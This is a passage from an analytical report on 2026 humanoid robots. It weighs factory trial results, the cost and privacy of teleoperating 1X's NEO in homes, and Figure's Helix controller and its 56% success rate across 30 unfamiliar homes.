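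In September 2026, AgiBot co-founder Yao Maoqing forecast that robot models would reach the equivalent of GPT-3.5, the language model behind the first ChatGPT, within three to five years (Ang, 2026, *Humanoids will have their 'GPT-3.5' moment within 5 years*). That would put the breakthrough between 2029 and 2031, at or after the end of the near term.

### Chinese factories and Galbot's S1

A few Chinese trials have better published results than those in Western car plants. Xinhua reports that a robot called the G2 completed 2,283 tasks without an error in eight hours at an electronics manufacturer, or one every 12.6 seconds. If every task was equally likely to fail, this suggests a true success rate of at least 99.87%. That would be good enough for many jobs, though the figure comes from one trial that the company chose to publicise. Xinhua names the maker as PIABOT, but the robot may be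 the same as AgiBot's G2, which is used on electronics and car-parts lines.

On another line, a G2 took as little as 12.9 seconds to tap holes in aluminium seat-belt parts, a job that had taken a worker about 18 seconds. Few humanoids can work faster than a person. But tapping holes in identical parts is ideal work for a specialised machine, and Xinhua doesn't compare the robot with one.

Results at Xiaomi's car plant are less impressive. Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026) reports a 98% success rate at a self-tapping nut station and 90% for sorting console covers and folding bins. At 90%, the sorting job would need frequent help or automatic retries.

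In clothing factories, Aitu's robots separate pieces of fabric with 97% success, and over 98% of the sewing that follows meets quality standards, so about 95 of every 100 attempts would end in acceptable work. These figures cover one product and one type of fabric. Aitu estimates that a robot would pay for itself in about 18 months. To do that, a robot at the T1's price would have to save about 5,000 yuan a month, excluding integration costs. Many Chinese factory workers cost more than that, so a low price can make up for some lack of speed. Prof G Media's *Why Tech Is Irrationally Obsessed With Humanoid Robots* cites UBTECH's own report that its humanoids are 30% to 50% less efficient than workers. Even at half a worker's pace, a robot could do one person's shift of work in two shifts.

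Galbot's S1 is the most relevant of these robots to the question of shape. It has two arms on a wheeled base and is meant for heavy loads in factories and warehouses. According to Yang (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%*, Galbot launched the S1 in January 2026 and announced in March that it had passed its acceptance check on a production line at the battery maker CATL. Counterpoint's English text mentions only "successful testing", a weaker claim, because acceptance normally means the customer has agreed that the machine meets its requirements. Neither version gives the robot's pace, its success rate or how often people had to intervene. If the S1 does well, it will count as a success for humanoids in market figures, even though it has no legs.

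Probably no more than a few thousand humanoids do regular factory or warehouse work. If 18% of the 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026 went to such sites, about 6,800 are there, and Counterpoint's Ethan Qi says these deployments are still mainly experimental. Infox.ru reports that Toyota plans to put 400,000 humanoids in its factories, over ten times the number all makers shipped in those nine months, but the report gives no clear timetable.

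## Household chores: 1X's NEO and its remote operators

A home has dozens of jobs that each take a few minutes, whereas a factory repeats a few jobs thousands of times a week. Nobody will ever build specialised machines for many of these household jobs. Homes are also harder for robots, because every kitchen is different and nobody is on duty to help when something goes wrong. 1X Technologies, which began in Norway and now builds robots in California, has been taking orders for its home humanoid, NEO, since October 2025. When NEO can't do a chore alone, someone at 1X can steer it over the internet.

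### Which chores justify a machine

An appliance that does one chore is worth buying when:

n × t × v > K

Here n is the number of uses a year, t is the hours saved per use, v is the value the household puts on an hour of its time, and K is the appliance's yearly cost, including a share of its purchase price. The table uses round, invented numbers for a family that values its time at $20 an hour.

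| Chore | Uses a year | Minutes saved per use | Value a year | Yearly cost of a machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washing clothes | 250 | 60 | $5,000 | $150 |
| Washing dishes | 300 | 15 | $1,500 | $150 |
| Vacuuming | 150 | 15 | $750 | $150 |
| Tidying rooms | 365 | 15 | $1,825 | No machine on sale |
| Loading and emptying the dishwasher | 300 | 6 | $600 | No machine on sale |
| Making beds | 365 | 3 | $365 | No machine on sale |
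| Fetching things | 1,000 | 1 | $333 | No machine on sale |

The washing machine, the dishwasher and the robot vacuum are each worth several times what they cost. A bed-making machine would have to cost less than $365 a year to be worthwhile, and it would have to fit around the bed. Tidying is worth more to this family than a dishwasher, but it is hundreds of different jobs, because shoes, toys, cups and letters each need a different grip and go in a different place. A machine that could do all of them would be a general-purpose robot. Chores like these form a long tail of tasks, each too rare or too varied to justify its own machine.

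A general-purpose robot can add up the small gains. It pays for itself when:

Sum over all chores of n × [p × t × v − (1 − p) × F] > K

K is now the robot's yearly cost, p is its success rate, and F is the cost of one failure. Each success saves t hours, while a failure saves no time and leaves something to clear up or replace.

This formula doesn't include the robot's speed. If the family is out, a robot that spends all afternoon on the dishes saves them as much time as a quick one. Slowness therefore matters much less at home than in a warehouse, provided the robot works without help.

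In recent years of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' American Time Use Survey, people aged 15 and over have averaged roughly 20 minutes a day on indoor cleaning, 10 on laundry and 8 on clearing up after meals. They also spend about half an hour preparing food, but NEO can't cook yet, according to TechRadar's *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today*. Excluding cooking, two average adults do about 75 minutes of these chores a day, or 456 hours a year.

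Suppose a robot attempts two thirds of that, or 304 hours a year, in chores that would each take a person ten minutes, and that each failure costs $2 on average, mostly in clean-up time.

| Success rate | Hours saved a year | Value at $20 an hour | Cost of failures | Net value a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 158 | $3,160 | $1,750 | $1,410 |
| 80% | 243 | $4,860 | $730 | $4,130 |
| 95% | 289 | $5,780 | $180 | $5,600 |
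| 100% | 304 | $6,080 | $0 | $6,080 |

At $499 a month, NEO costs $5,988 a year. Buying it for $20,000 costs about the same if it lasts five years and annual upkeep is 10% of the price. Even if NEO succeeded at every task, this couple would be only $92 a year better off. At an 80% success rate, they would have to value their time at about $28 an hour to break even. At the 52% that Physical Intelligence's robots averaged, NEO would be worth less than a quarter of what it costs.

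A family with small children has more to clear up, so the robot would save it more time. Some customers would also value the help at far more than $20 an hour. eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* reports that 1X eventually wants to help elderly parents and people with disabilities, though the company admits it is still working out how. Someone who can't bend down may need the robot only once a day, to pick up a dropped phone, but the alternative could be a paid carer. They are also less able to step in when the robot gets stuck, so reliability matters even more.

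### NEO's body, hands and software

NEO is 168 cm tall and weighs 30 kg, less than half as much as the Figure 02 robot at BMW. According to 1X's order page, *NEO*, the robot can carry 25 kg, and each arm can handle about 8 kg. The motors move the joints by pulling on tendons, which keeps the limbs light and lets them give way when pushed. A layer of soft polymer covers the body under a washable knitted suit.

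NEO's battery lasts four hours, which is ample for an hour or two of chores. Six minutes of quick charging adds another hour, and the robot plugs itself in. Its two legs are useful in a house with stairs, though other companies are trying wheels.

In July 2026, 1X presented new hands for NEO that can each make 25 separate joint movements, up from 22 at launch. According to Darth Sahara's *Робот NEO от 1X получил новые суперчувствительные кисти с 25 степенями свободы* (2026), they can position a finger to within 0.2 mm, sense how hard they are squeezing, put together Lego bricks and close a zip. They are also waterproof, which a robot needs for washing up. Their sense of touch addresses one of Brooks's main objections, that robots can't become dexterous without it.

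Better hands are of little use without software that can control them well. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, points out that NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. A hand that can hold a wine glass without crushing it is useful only if the software also recognises the glass, finds space for it in the cupboard and detects when the glass is about to slip. Physical Intelligence's results with simple grippers also suggest that for many chores the software may be a bigger obstacle than the hand.

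NEO's main model is Redwood, a VLA small enough to run on the robot's onboard computer. 1X says that Redwood gives the first owners "basic autonomy" and that NEO will gain abilities over time. In January 2026, 1X announced a second approach, the 1X World Model, which learns from internet video as well as recordings from robots. It generates a video of what should happen next, then computes the movements that would produce it. Because many internet videos show people doing housework, this could give NEO some idea of how to do a chore that no operator has demonstrated.

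1X says the World Model lets NEO generate and carry out actions in countless scenarios. A household also needs to know how often the robot succeeds, but the company gives no success rate for chores in its launch post or on its order page. Figure has been more specific about how its own model performs in unfamiliar homes.

The functions that 1X promised from the first day are modest. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) lists opening doors for guests, fetching items and turning off the lights at night. A cheap smart bulb can handle the lights. If the other two save ten minutes a day, the household pays $100 for each of the five hours it saves a month. NEO can also hold conversations, set reminders and suggest recipes, but a phone can do the same, so these functions don't require arms or legs.

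### Reviews and deliveries

Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal ran the best-known independent test of NEO before its launch. DroneXL (2025) reports that a remote operator controlled the robot for every task and could see through its cameras. NEO took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2025) describes NEO as slow and reports that it sometimes falls over.

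This test shows that NEO's body can do some housework when a person controls it, but it isn't evidence that Redwood can do the same chores. 1X's launch video has the same limitation. It shows NEO doing laundry, emptying a dishwasher and vacuuming, but viewers can't tell from the movements alone whether a person or software is controlling the robot.

Robotics journalist Steve Crowe had watched many humanoid demonstrations and had yet to see a robot finish a household chore. His article *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid* (2025) uses laundry as an example. The robot would have to empty the pockets, treat stains, sort the clothes, wash them, dry them, fold them and put them away. If it succeeded at each of the seven steps 90% of the time, it would finish the whole job only 48% of the time. At 95% per step, it would finish 70% of the time. A robot that only folds is still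 some help, but someone has to be at home to do the other steps.

Little seems to have changed in the year after the launch. Computerra's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры* (October 2026) still describes NEO as a robot on sale for $20,000 and controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

1X took 10,000 preorders in the first five days. Each required only a refundable $200 deposit, so customers put down about $2 million for robots that would cost them $200 million to buy. The preorders show a good deal of curiosity, but many customers may change their minds when they have to pay the rest.

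In *NEO Factory* (30 April 2026), 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told customers asking where their robots were that some would get a NEO in 2026 and others later. The factory in Hayward, California, had begun full-scale production, but 1X was giving priority to its own staff, who were testing the robots at home. In *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (July 2026), Mielnik expected the first American homes to receive a NEO at the end of the year. By early December 2026, neither 1X nor a major news outlet seems to have confirmed a delivery to a paying customer, and subscribers will have to wait longer than buyers.

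According to the April update, the factory had made 17,000 motors since production began. NEO's hands, arms, neck, spine and legs have 75 joint movements, so if each needs its own motor, 17,000 is enough for about 230 robots. 1X says it can make up to 10,000 robots a year and plans to reach a rate of over 100,000 a year by the end of 2027. In April it was clearly still far below 10,000 a year, although production may have sped up since.

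### What a remote operator costs

If NEO saves its owners an hour a day, $499 a month is about $16.60 per hour saved. Many people would pay that. But at $20 an hour, the fee covers only 25 hours of a remote operator's time a month, or 50 minutes a day, and leaves nothing for the robot, repairs or the rest of 1X's staff. If 1X has to recover the $20,000 price over five years, $333 of each month's fee goes toward the robot, and the remaining $166 pays for about 8 hours of an operator's time, or a little under two hours a week.

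Customers who buy the robot could cost 1X even more. An hour of operator time a day costs $7,300 a year, which would exceed the robot's $20,000 price in less than three years. 1X will therefore have to limit the sessions, charge for them or quickly make them unnecessary.

An hour of an operator's time also saves the household much less than an hour. At the pace in Stern's test, loading 30 items into a dishwasher would take 50 minutes and cost nearly $17 in wages, while most people can do it in five minutes. A slow robot is acceptable when it works alone, but a teleoperated one needs an operator who has to be paid for every minute.

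The operators also need managers, training and somewhere to work. If each robot used 25 hours of operator time a month, 10,000 robots would need 250,000 hours, or full-time work for about 1,600 people. For 100,000 robots, 1X would need about 16,000 operators. It could hire in countries with lower wages. At $5 an hour, the whole $499 would pay for about 100 hours instead of 25. However, a long-distance connection adds delay, which makes careful movements harder.

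Crowe thinks 1X should make a business of teleoperation instead of treating it as a temporary embarrassment. An operator can finish in one house and start in another a few seconds later, whereas a cleaner has to travel. One research firm estimated worldwide spending on home cleaning at about $386 billion in 2024. Crowe suggests that remote workers could also use the robots in hotels and homes for the elderly.

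A robot could cost less per hour of work in a hotel or care home than in a private home, because there would be enough work to keep it busy all day. If NEO costs $4,000 a year over its life and works one hour a day, it costs $11 an hour before wages and repairs. At eight hours a day, that would fall to $1.40.

Tau Robotics, a startup in San Francisco, gets more use from each robot by taking it from home to home in a minivan. ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the company began selling cleaning in July at $30 an hour. Its chief executive, Alex Koch, said that current AI can't fully control a humanoid, so a person operates the robot from a central location with help from AI. Koch said many of the first customers had rarely or never used a human cleaner.

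According to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, Tau opened its pilot to 1,000 households, and its robots cost $50,000 each to make. Maxam (2026), in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, reports that the company has expanded to Los Angeles and usually sends two robots to each clean. The operator decides when to let a robot act by itself and when to take over.

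Tau probably can't make money from this yet. Over five years of 2,000 hours each, a $50,000 robot costs $5 an hour. If the $30 covers both robots, and each needs its own operator at $20 an hour, Tau spends $50 an hour to earn $30, before paying for the van and its driver. The $30 would cover the robots and operator only if one person could operate both robots. Tau may be willing to lose money for now because it gains recordings and experience from every visit.

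Koch said that vacuuming already works "pretty well" and that wiping a kitchen counter is "pretty doable". Vacuuming is a poor example, because cheap specialised robots already do it without an operator. One of them, the drone maker DJI's ROMO, went on sale in Europe the day before NEO's launch, according to DroneXL. Ken Goldberg, an engineering professor at Berkeley with 40 years of experience in the field, doubts that Tau's humanoids can come close to cleaning a house usefully. He thinks even picking objects up off the floor, which is a large part of tidying, is a challenge for today's robots.

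### Turning operator sessions into training data

1X hopes to gradually reduce its need for remote operators by training NEO on their work. An owner who wants NEO to do an unfamiliar chore can book a session with an operator, whom the company calls a 1X Expert. While the expert does the chore, the robot can record its camera footage, its joint positions and the expert's movements. 1X can then use these recordings to train a model to produce similar movements in similar scenes, and send the new version to every NEO.

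Operators' corrections are especially useful for training. When a model gets stuck and an operator takes over, the recording shows how to recover from a mistake the model actually makes. A skilled person demonstrating the whole chore might never make that mistake, so the model would never see how to recover from it.

The investment researchers at Contrary Research call the plan a "data flywheel", in which robots working in homes produce data used to improve them. 1X chose homes before factories partly because it believes the variety among homes makes them the best place to train a general-purpose robot. A factory robot might handle the same bin all year, while 10,000 NEOs would work in thousands of different kitchens.

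A large fleet could especially help with rare chores. If each household asked NEO to take down the curtains twice a year, one robot would get too few attempts to learn from, but 10,000 homes would give 1X 20,000 examples a year. If NEO can learn from as little data as Physical Intelligence's robots did, 1X should soon have enough recordings, and the harder problem will be making NEO reliable in homes it hasn't seen.

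The data would be expensive. If each of 10,000 subscribers used 25 hours of operator time a month, 1X would pay about $5 million a month in wages, all the revenue from those subscriptions. It would need investors to pay for everything else until the robots improved.

1X has also had to start collecting data without customers. Robots in employees' homes provide some of it, and others have been stocking parts and doing basic warehouse work at the factory. Employees are probably more patient than customers and quicker to move a chair out of the way, so the robots may look more capable in employees' homes than they will in customers' homes.

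The best measure of progress would be how many hours NEO works autonomously per intervention. The table shows how this affects operator costs if the robot works 60 hours a month, each intervention takes ten minutes and the operator earns $20 an hour.

| Autonomous work per intervention | Interventions a month | Operator's cost a month |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 144 | $480 |
| 1 hour | 51 | $171 |
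| 5 hours | 12 | $39 |
| 20 hours | 3 | $10 |

At one intervention for every 15 minutes of autonomous work, the operator costs almost as much as the subscription. At one an hour, the cost is close to the $166 a month that remains after paying for the robot. Increasing the time between interventions from 5 hours to 20 saves only another $29 a month, but it matters a lot to the owners because a stranger would look into their home three times a month instead of twelve. These costs apply only if operators always have another robot to help while they wait. 1X will pay more if it has to keep spare operators for busy evenings.

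1X gives no such figure in its launch post, order page or April update. If it does publish one, it should keep the mix of chores fixed, because a robot can go longer without help by attempting only the simplest ones. It should count the times owners step in as well as operators' sessions. It should also report newly delivered robots separately, since the average across all homes could improve just because older robots had adapted to their homes.

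### Privacy

Teleoperation lets a stranger see into the home through a camera that moves from room to room. Crowe argues that even if 1X has vetted its operators and encrypted the data, it must still protect people and tell them when a person is controlling the robot. According to The Robot Report, NEO's owners can set no-go zones, and its software can blur faces in what the operator sees.

Both protections have gaps. A NEO that can't enter the bedroom can't make the bed or put clothes away, so a household that wants more privacy gets less help from the robot. Blurring faces still leaves other private details visible, such as letters on a table, medicine in a cabinet or the layout of the house. Visitors and children, who haven't agreed to the terms, also appear in the pictures.

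A human cleaner, whom many people are happy to give a key, also sees most of this but doesn't usually film the house. 1X's plan depends on keeping recordings and training models on them. Before subscribing, a customer should find out how long 1X keeps the recordings, whether it will delete them on request, and whether NEO still works for people who don't share any.

Crowe cites an earlier remark by Kyle Vogt, who is building a home robot at another startup, The Bot Company, that consumers sometimes accept privacy trade-offs more readily than people expect. Vogt's examples were Airbnb and Uber. People did get used to sleeping in strangers' houses and riding in their cars, but only for a night or half an hour at a time, whereas NEO would be in the house all year.

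Owners can also steer NEO themselves from anywhere in the world through an app and a headset, which creates a security risk. Anyone who stole the login might be able to control a machine that can walk around and open doors, whereas a hacked camera only lets an intruder watch. The feature is also of little use for saving time because, as a reader of Crowe's article objected, cleaning your house remotely takes as long as cleaning it in person.

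### Harm to people and pets

NEO's low weight is its main safety advantage. If its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres in a fall, it releases about 235 joules, less than half as much as a 70 kg humanoid. The covered joints can't pinch fingers, and the soft body spreads the force of a collision. 1X gives NEO a head injury score of less than 250, on a scale where 1,000 was long the limit in car crash tests. The order page doesn't describe how 1X ran the test, so it's hard to know which accidents the score covers.

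A soft body also can't make everything the robot does safe. The same page lists a top running speed of 6.2 metres per second and a hand speed of 8 metres per second. At full running speed the robot would have about 577 joules of kinetic energy, more than twice the energy of its fall, so 1X has to keep it much slower indoors. Objects that NEO holds, such as a mug of coffee or a glass bowl, have no padding and may be more dangerous than the robot itself.

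Small children and pets are the hardest to protect because they are low down, move suddenly and don't know to stay clear. An adult can learn to keep away when the robot is on the stairs, but a dog may run between its legs. An operator may not prevent an accident, because the video arrives late. With a delay of a quarter of a second, a dog running at 4 metres per second covers a metre before the operator sees it move. The robot therefore must be able to stop by itself even when a person is steering.

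ISO's draft safety standard for robots that balance doesn't cover homes, and a family can't fence off a robot's work area the way a warehouse can. The safest early use of NEO would therefore be chores in a room or house with no people or pets in it. That would also suit a slow robot, but it rules out much of the fetching and companionship that 1X advertises.

### Hiring a cleaner instead

For $499 a month, a household could instead hire a cleaner for three hours a week at about $38 an hour. The cleaner can scrub the shower, change the sheets and clean under the sofa on the first visit, without anyone teaching them each room, and can usually tell rubbish from a child's drawing. To be worth more than the cleaner, NEO would have to do many small jobs well.

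Unlike a weekly cleaner, NEO could deal every day with the dishes, laundry and clutter that make up much of the 75 minutes of daily housework. To match the $38 cleaner's hourly price, it would have to save its owners about 13 hours a month, or 26 minutes a day, without creating extra work. That is far less than the hour a day in the earlier calculation, so a household that already pays a cleaner should find NEO easier to justify, provided it can replace those visits.

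For now, a household that wants cleaner floors and already has a weekly cleaner would do better to keep the cleaner and buy a robot vacuum than to subscribe to NEO. The subscription has a six-month minimum, so trying NEO would cost at least $2,994, whereas the household can stop using a cleaner after one bad visit.

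## Figure's Helix: one learned controller tested in 30 unfamiliar homes

Figure has published a success rate for its humanoids doing household chores, while 1X gives none for NEO. In September 2026, Figure tested its robots on three chores in 30 unfamiliar homes, and they completed 56% of the trials. The robots ran the latest version of Helix, a learned controller that Figure introduced in February 2025.

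### From camera images to joint movements

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a version of Helix in which three neural networks, running at different speeds, turn an instruction such as carrying the bowls to the counter into movement.

The slowest network, System 2, compresses the camera images and the instruction into a short list of numbers that represents the current goal. The list is useful only because the next network has learned to act on it, since no number in it means "bowl" or "counter".

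System 1 combines the latest list with images from cameras in the head and palms, pressure readings from the fingertips, and current joint positions. It then sets a target for every joint, from the legs to the individual fingers, 200 times a second.

System 0 turns those targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced. It uses the state of the joints and the motion of the body, but no images. It has 10 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 7 billion for System 2 in the original Helix.

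Figure uses several networks because a model large enough to recognise thousands of objects is too slow to control fingers. In the original Helix, System 2 updated its list seven to nine times a second. A robot walking at 1 metre per second would move about 12 cm between those updates, 5 mm between updates from System 1, and 1 mm between updates from System 0. If a bowl starts to slip, System 1 can tighten the grip long before System 2 processes another image.

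The older method is to write separate programs for walking and grasping and connect them with rules. The robot walks to the dishwasher, stops, steadies itself, reaches, grasps and walks again. But lifting a stack of plates shifts the robot's balance, and every step changes what its arms can reach. Programmers have to anticipate these effects or make the robot stand still whenever it uses its hands. System 1 controls the arms and legs together, so the robot can move its feet while it reaches.

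Separate programs are easier to fix than a learned controller. An engineer can find the rule that made the robot let go of a plate and change it. Fixing a learned controller usually means training it on more data, then checking that the extra training hasn't made the robot worse at something else.

### How Figure trained the networks

People teleoperated robots for about 500 hours to record data for the original Helix. Each recording also needed a matching instruction. Figure's *Helix* explains that the company showed clips to a model that understands images and text and asked it what instruction would have produced the movement.

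Training then repeats the same few steps millions of times. The networks receive the images and instruction from one moment of a recording and predict a movement. The training software compares this with what the operator did and slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference. A common measure of the difference is:

L = average of (predicted movement − operator's movement)²

The software traces the error back through System 1 into System 2, so System 2 learns to produce lists that help System 1 move correctly. During training, Figure also gave System 2 slightly older images than it gave System 1, because on a real robot System 2's output is always a little out of date.

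Figure trained System 0 differently, entirely in simulation. It started with more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement, which it converted to fit the robot's joints. System 0 then learned to copy these movements by trial and error, controlling simulated robots in over 200,000 simulations at once. Even at real-time speed, one hour of this would give it about 23 years of practice. Figure varied the conditions between simulations so that System 0 would also work on real robots, which never match a simulation exactly.

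System 0, a single learned controller, replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. It serves every task, because all tasks need balance and coordination. However, much of what it does is necessary only because the robot has legs.

Figure calls Helix 02 a single neural system, though it consists of three networks and the company trained at least one of them separately. It still counts as end-to-end learned control because no hand-written, task-specific rules come between the sensors and the joints.

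### From groceries to a full dishwasher

The original Helix controlled only the upper body, with 35 separate joint movements. In February 2025 (the date given in Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*), two robots running identical copies of it put away groceries that neither had handled before. One robot passed the other a bag of cookies to put in a drawer. When someone asked for "the desert item", a robot picked up a toy cactus, although nobody had shown it how to respond to that request. Figure says its robots picked up thousands of unfamiliar objects, but it doesn't say how often they failed.

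Helix also learned habits from the demonstrations without anyone programming them. Figure's *Scaling Helix* describes a parcel-sorting robot that patted wrinkled plastic flat so that a scanner could read the label. A programmer would have had to anticipate the problem, then write code to detect a wrinkle and decide where to press.

Helix 02 extended the learned controller to the legs. *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* (Ngo, 2026) describes a demonstration that Figure released on 27 January 2026. A robot emptied a dishwasher, put the dishes away in cabinets across the kitchen, refilled the machine and started it. It performed 61 actions in four minutes, or about four seconds per action. When its hands were full, it closed a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot. By comparison, in the Wall Street Journal's test, NEO needed about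 five minutes to load three items while a person controlled it.

Other videos show Helix 02 unscrewing a bottle cap, taking a single pill out of an organiser and pushing exactly 5 ml from a syringe. In Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy*, a robot sidesteps between a sofa and a coffee table while it works. For this chore, the company kept the architecture it had used for earlier ones and changed the training data.

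These videos show that the robot could do each job at least once, but not that it could do it reliably. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* points out that Figure had also collected the training data in the places where the robots would work, which gave them an advantage. A robot that had learned to fill the dishwasher in one kitchen might need new recordings for another.

### How errors add up over 61 steps

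Errors multiply over a long task, as they did in the seven-step laundry example, and the dishwasher task has 61 steps. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and a single error ruins the task, then:

P = pⁿ

Rearranging the formula gives the reliability each step needs, p = P^(1/n), where P is the success rate for the whole task. The table applies this to the dishwasher task.

| Success rate per step | Success rate for the whole task | Average number of steps per error |
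|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4% | 20 |
| 99% | 54% | 100 |
| 99.5% | 74% | 200 |
| 99.9% | 94% | 1,000 |
| 99.92% | 95% | 1,250 |

Raising the success rate for the whole task from 54% to 95% requires cutting errors per step by a factor of about twelve. An unreliable robot can still produce a convincing video, because at 99% success per step, Figure would need about two attempts on average to film a perfect run.

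The formula assumes that the robot can't correct its mistakes, but teaching it to notice and retry them can be as valuable as making it commit a tenth as many. Suppose it notices 90% of its mistakes and gets one more try, which is as likely to succeed as the first. If each try succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that a step fails drops from 1% to about 0.11%, and the whole task succeeds 94% of the time instead of 54%.

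Real errors can also be worse than the formula suggests, because one mistake makes the next more likely. A robot that puts a bowl down crookedly has to stack the next one on top of it, a situation that may never have come up in its demonstrations.

### Recordings of people as training data

Teleoperation yields only one hour of data for each hour that a robot and an operator work together. People do housework all day without robots, so recordings of them could be much more plentiful. Figure began pursuing such recordings in 2025 through Project Go-Big, a partnership with the property company Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 homes. Cameras recorded what residents or workers saw as they went about their activities.

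Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that Helix learned from these videos alone, with no robot demonstrations, to walk through cluttered rooms in response to requests such as "go to the fridge". Walking to a place is an easy skill to transfer from human video to a robot, because the changing view shows how fast the person is moving and turning. Helix also output only a speed and direction for the robot's body. A wheeled base could follow the same commands, so this is weak evidence for Figure's view that a humanlike body makes human video especially useful.

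Figure has since built a much larger video collection called Index. Anyone can install its app and earn money by filming themselves doing tasks such as making a bed or stocking shelves. When Figure announced the project in *Introducing Index*, people had uploaded more than 16 million videos in four months, and the app was receiving 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day.

Variety matters as much as volume. According to Figure, every 1,000 hours of Index includes 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 places. The company filters out poor recordings, looks for users trying to cheat, and discards clips that are too similar to ones it already has. It then adjusts the mix of tasks and adds written descriptions. Without these steps, a contributor could earn money by repeatedly filming the same towel, and the robot would learn little from it.

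### The test in 30 homes

Figure announced Helix 2.5 on 17 September 2026. Helix 02 had started from an existing model that could process images and language, but Figure started Helix 2.5 from random parameters and trained it only on Index. Figure then fine-tuned the new network, training it further on a smaller set of data, to produce a separate version for each of three chores.

Adcock (2026) announced that Figure had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area for the test. The company collected no training data there. It also used toys, towels and bedding that did not appear in the training data for the three chores, and an AI model and then people checked that they were absent. The robots used the sofas, beds and tables already in the homes. Figure calls this a "zero-shot" test, but only the homes and objects were new, since it had trained the robots on the same chores elsewhere.

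The robot got no credit for finishing part of a chore, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. In the living room, the robot had to put all 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket. For laundry, it had to fold four towels and put them in a basket. To make a bed, it had to place two pillows and both top corners of the duvet near the head of the bed and spread the duvet flat. The time limits were generous, at one minute per toy and three minutes per towel.

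Figure ran the same test with an otherwise identical model without the Index training. 박 (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, copied the results from Figure's chart. The last column of the table, calculated from the error formula, shows how often the robot would have to succeed with each item to reach its overall score if errors were independent.

| Chore | Without Index | With Index | Implied success per item, with Index |
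|---|---|---|---|
| Folding four towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) | 89% per towel |
| Tidying 13 to 15 toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) | 94% per toy |
| Making a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) | 91% per pillow or corner |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) | |

Figure reports 9% in its text for the model without Index, but the counts in its chart work out to 8.3%. Either way, the difference between the two models is far too large to be due to chance. Based on 420 trials, the true success rate of Helix 2.5 in homes like these is probably between 52% and 61%. The range could be somewhat wider because trials in the same home tend to have similar results.

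Tidying has the robot's lowest score only because it involves the most items. At 94% per toy, the robot would put away about 13 of 14 toys on average, and most parents would be happy with that. But a trial fails if the robot misses a single toy, so the 40% score understates how useful the robot would be. The score also counts a toy left under the sofa and a safety stop as equal failures, though a safety stop matters much more to a family.

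By the household calculation for NEO, a robot that succeeded 56% of the time would be worth about $1,800 a year, less than a third of NEO's subscription. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) timed one living room in Figure's videos at about a minute and a half, but four towels took over five minutes. In the living room, a person handed the robot the basket, and the robot missed the last toy on its first grasp, then tried again from another angle.

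极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) says that the 30 rented homes still looked like well-lit show homes. An occupied home would be a harder test, with more clutter and with people and pets moving about.

The same article reports criticism from two competitors. Tony Zhao, who runs the home-robot company Sunday Robotics, argued that useful work requires reliability as well as the ability to cope with new places, and pointed to the 183 failures. Sunday's robot had folded clothes successfully in 778 of 785 attempts, or 99.1%. Each attempt involved one garment, whereas Figure's robot had to fold four towels in a row. A robot with a 99.1% success rate per item would still fold four in a row 96% of the time, well above Figure's 62%. The comparison is rough because the robots folded different things in different places.

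Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid systems at another company, went further and said the results prove that imitation learning can't generalise. He says a system generalises only if it works every time in a new place. That definition is too demanding, because the robots made 94 beds in homes they had never entered, so something they learned elsewhere must have carried over. But Zhao's objection is fair, and another of Figure's results supports it.

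爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate on the same work with half as much data for the task, even though Helix 02 had trained in the place where Figure tested it. Figure rightly presents this as a success, but it also means that Helix 02 failed about as often in a familiar place as Helix 2.5 did in unfamiliar ones. The robot is not yet reliable at these chores, and many of the 183 failures may therefore have had little to do with the new homes.

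### Whether more recordings would be enough

Figure believes more data will solve much of the remaining problem. It trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, the largest eight times the smallest. Each time the amount doubled, the models got better at predicting the robot's next movement. The improvement was so regular that Figure could predict the fourth model's error from the other three, missing by only 0.54% of the total improvement.

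This regularity would help Figure plan its spending, but nobody yet knows how a smaller prediction error affects the success rate. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of the data prevented a fifth of the remaining failures. A hundred times as much data would raise the success rate from 56% to about 90%, but reaching 99% would take more than 100,000 times as much, which is hardly possible. Figure would then also need other methods, such as training on the robots' own mistakes.

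The Index data may also have helped more directly than Figure suggests, by including many examples of the three chores tested. Figure points out that none of them made up more than 1.9% of the data, so the model wasn't trained mainly on the test tasks. But 1.9% of 100,000 hours of video would be 1,900 hours of a single chore, nearly four times all the teleoperated data behind the original Helix. Removing every clip of bed-making from Index and repeating the test would show how much the robots learned about bed-making from watching people do other things.

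Figure itself doesn't claim to have solved the problem of general-purpose humanoids (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*).

### Whether the human shape helped

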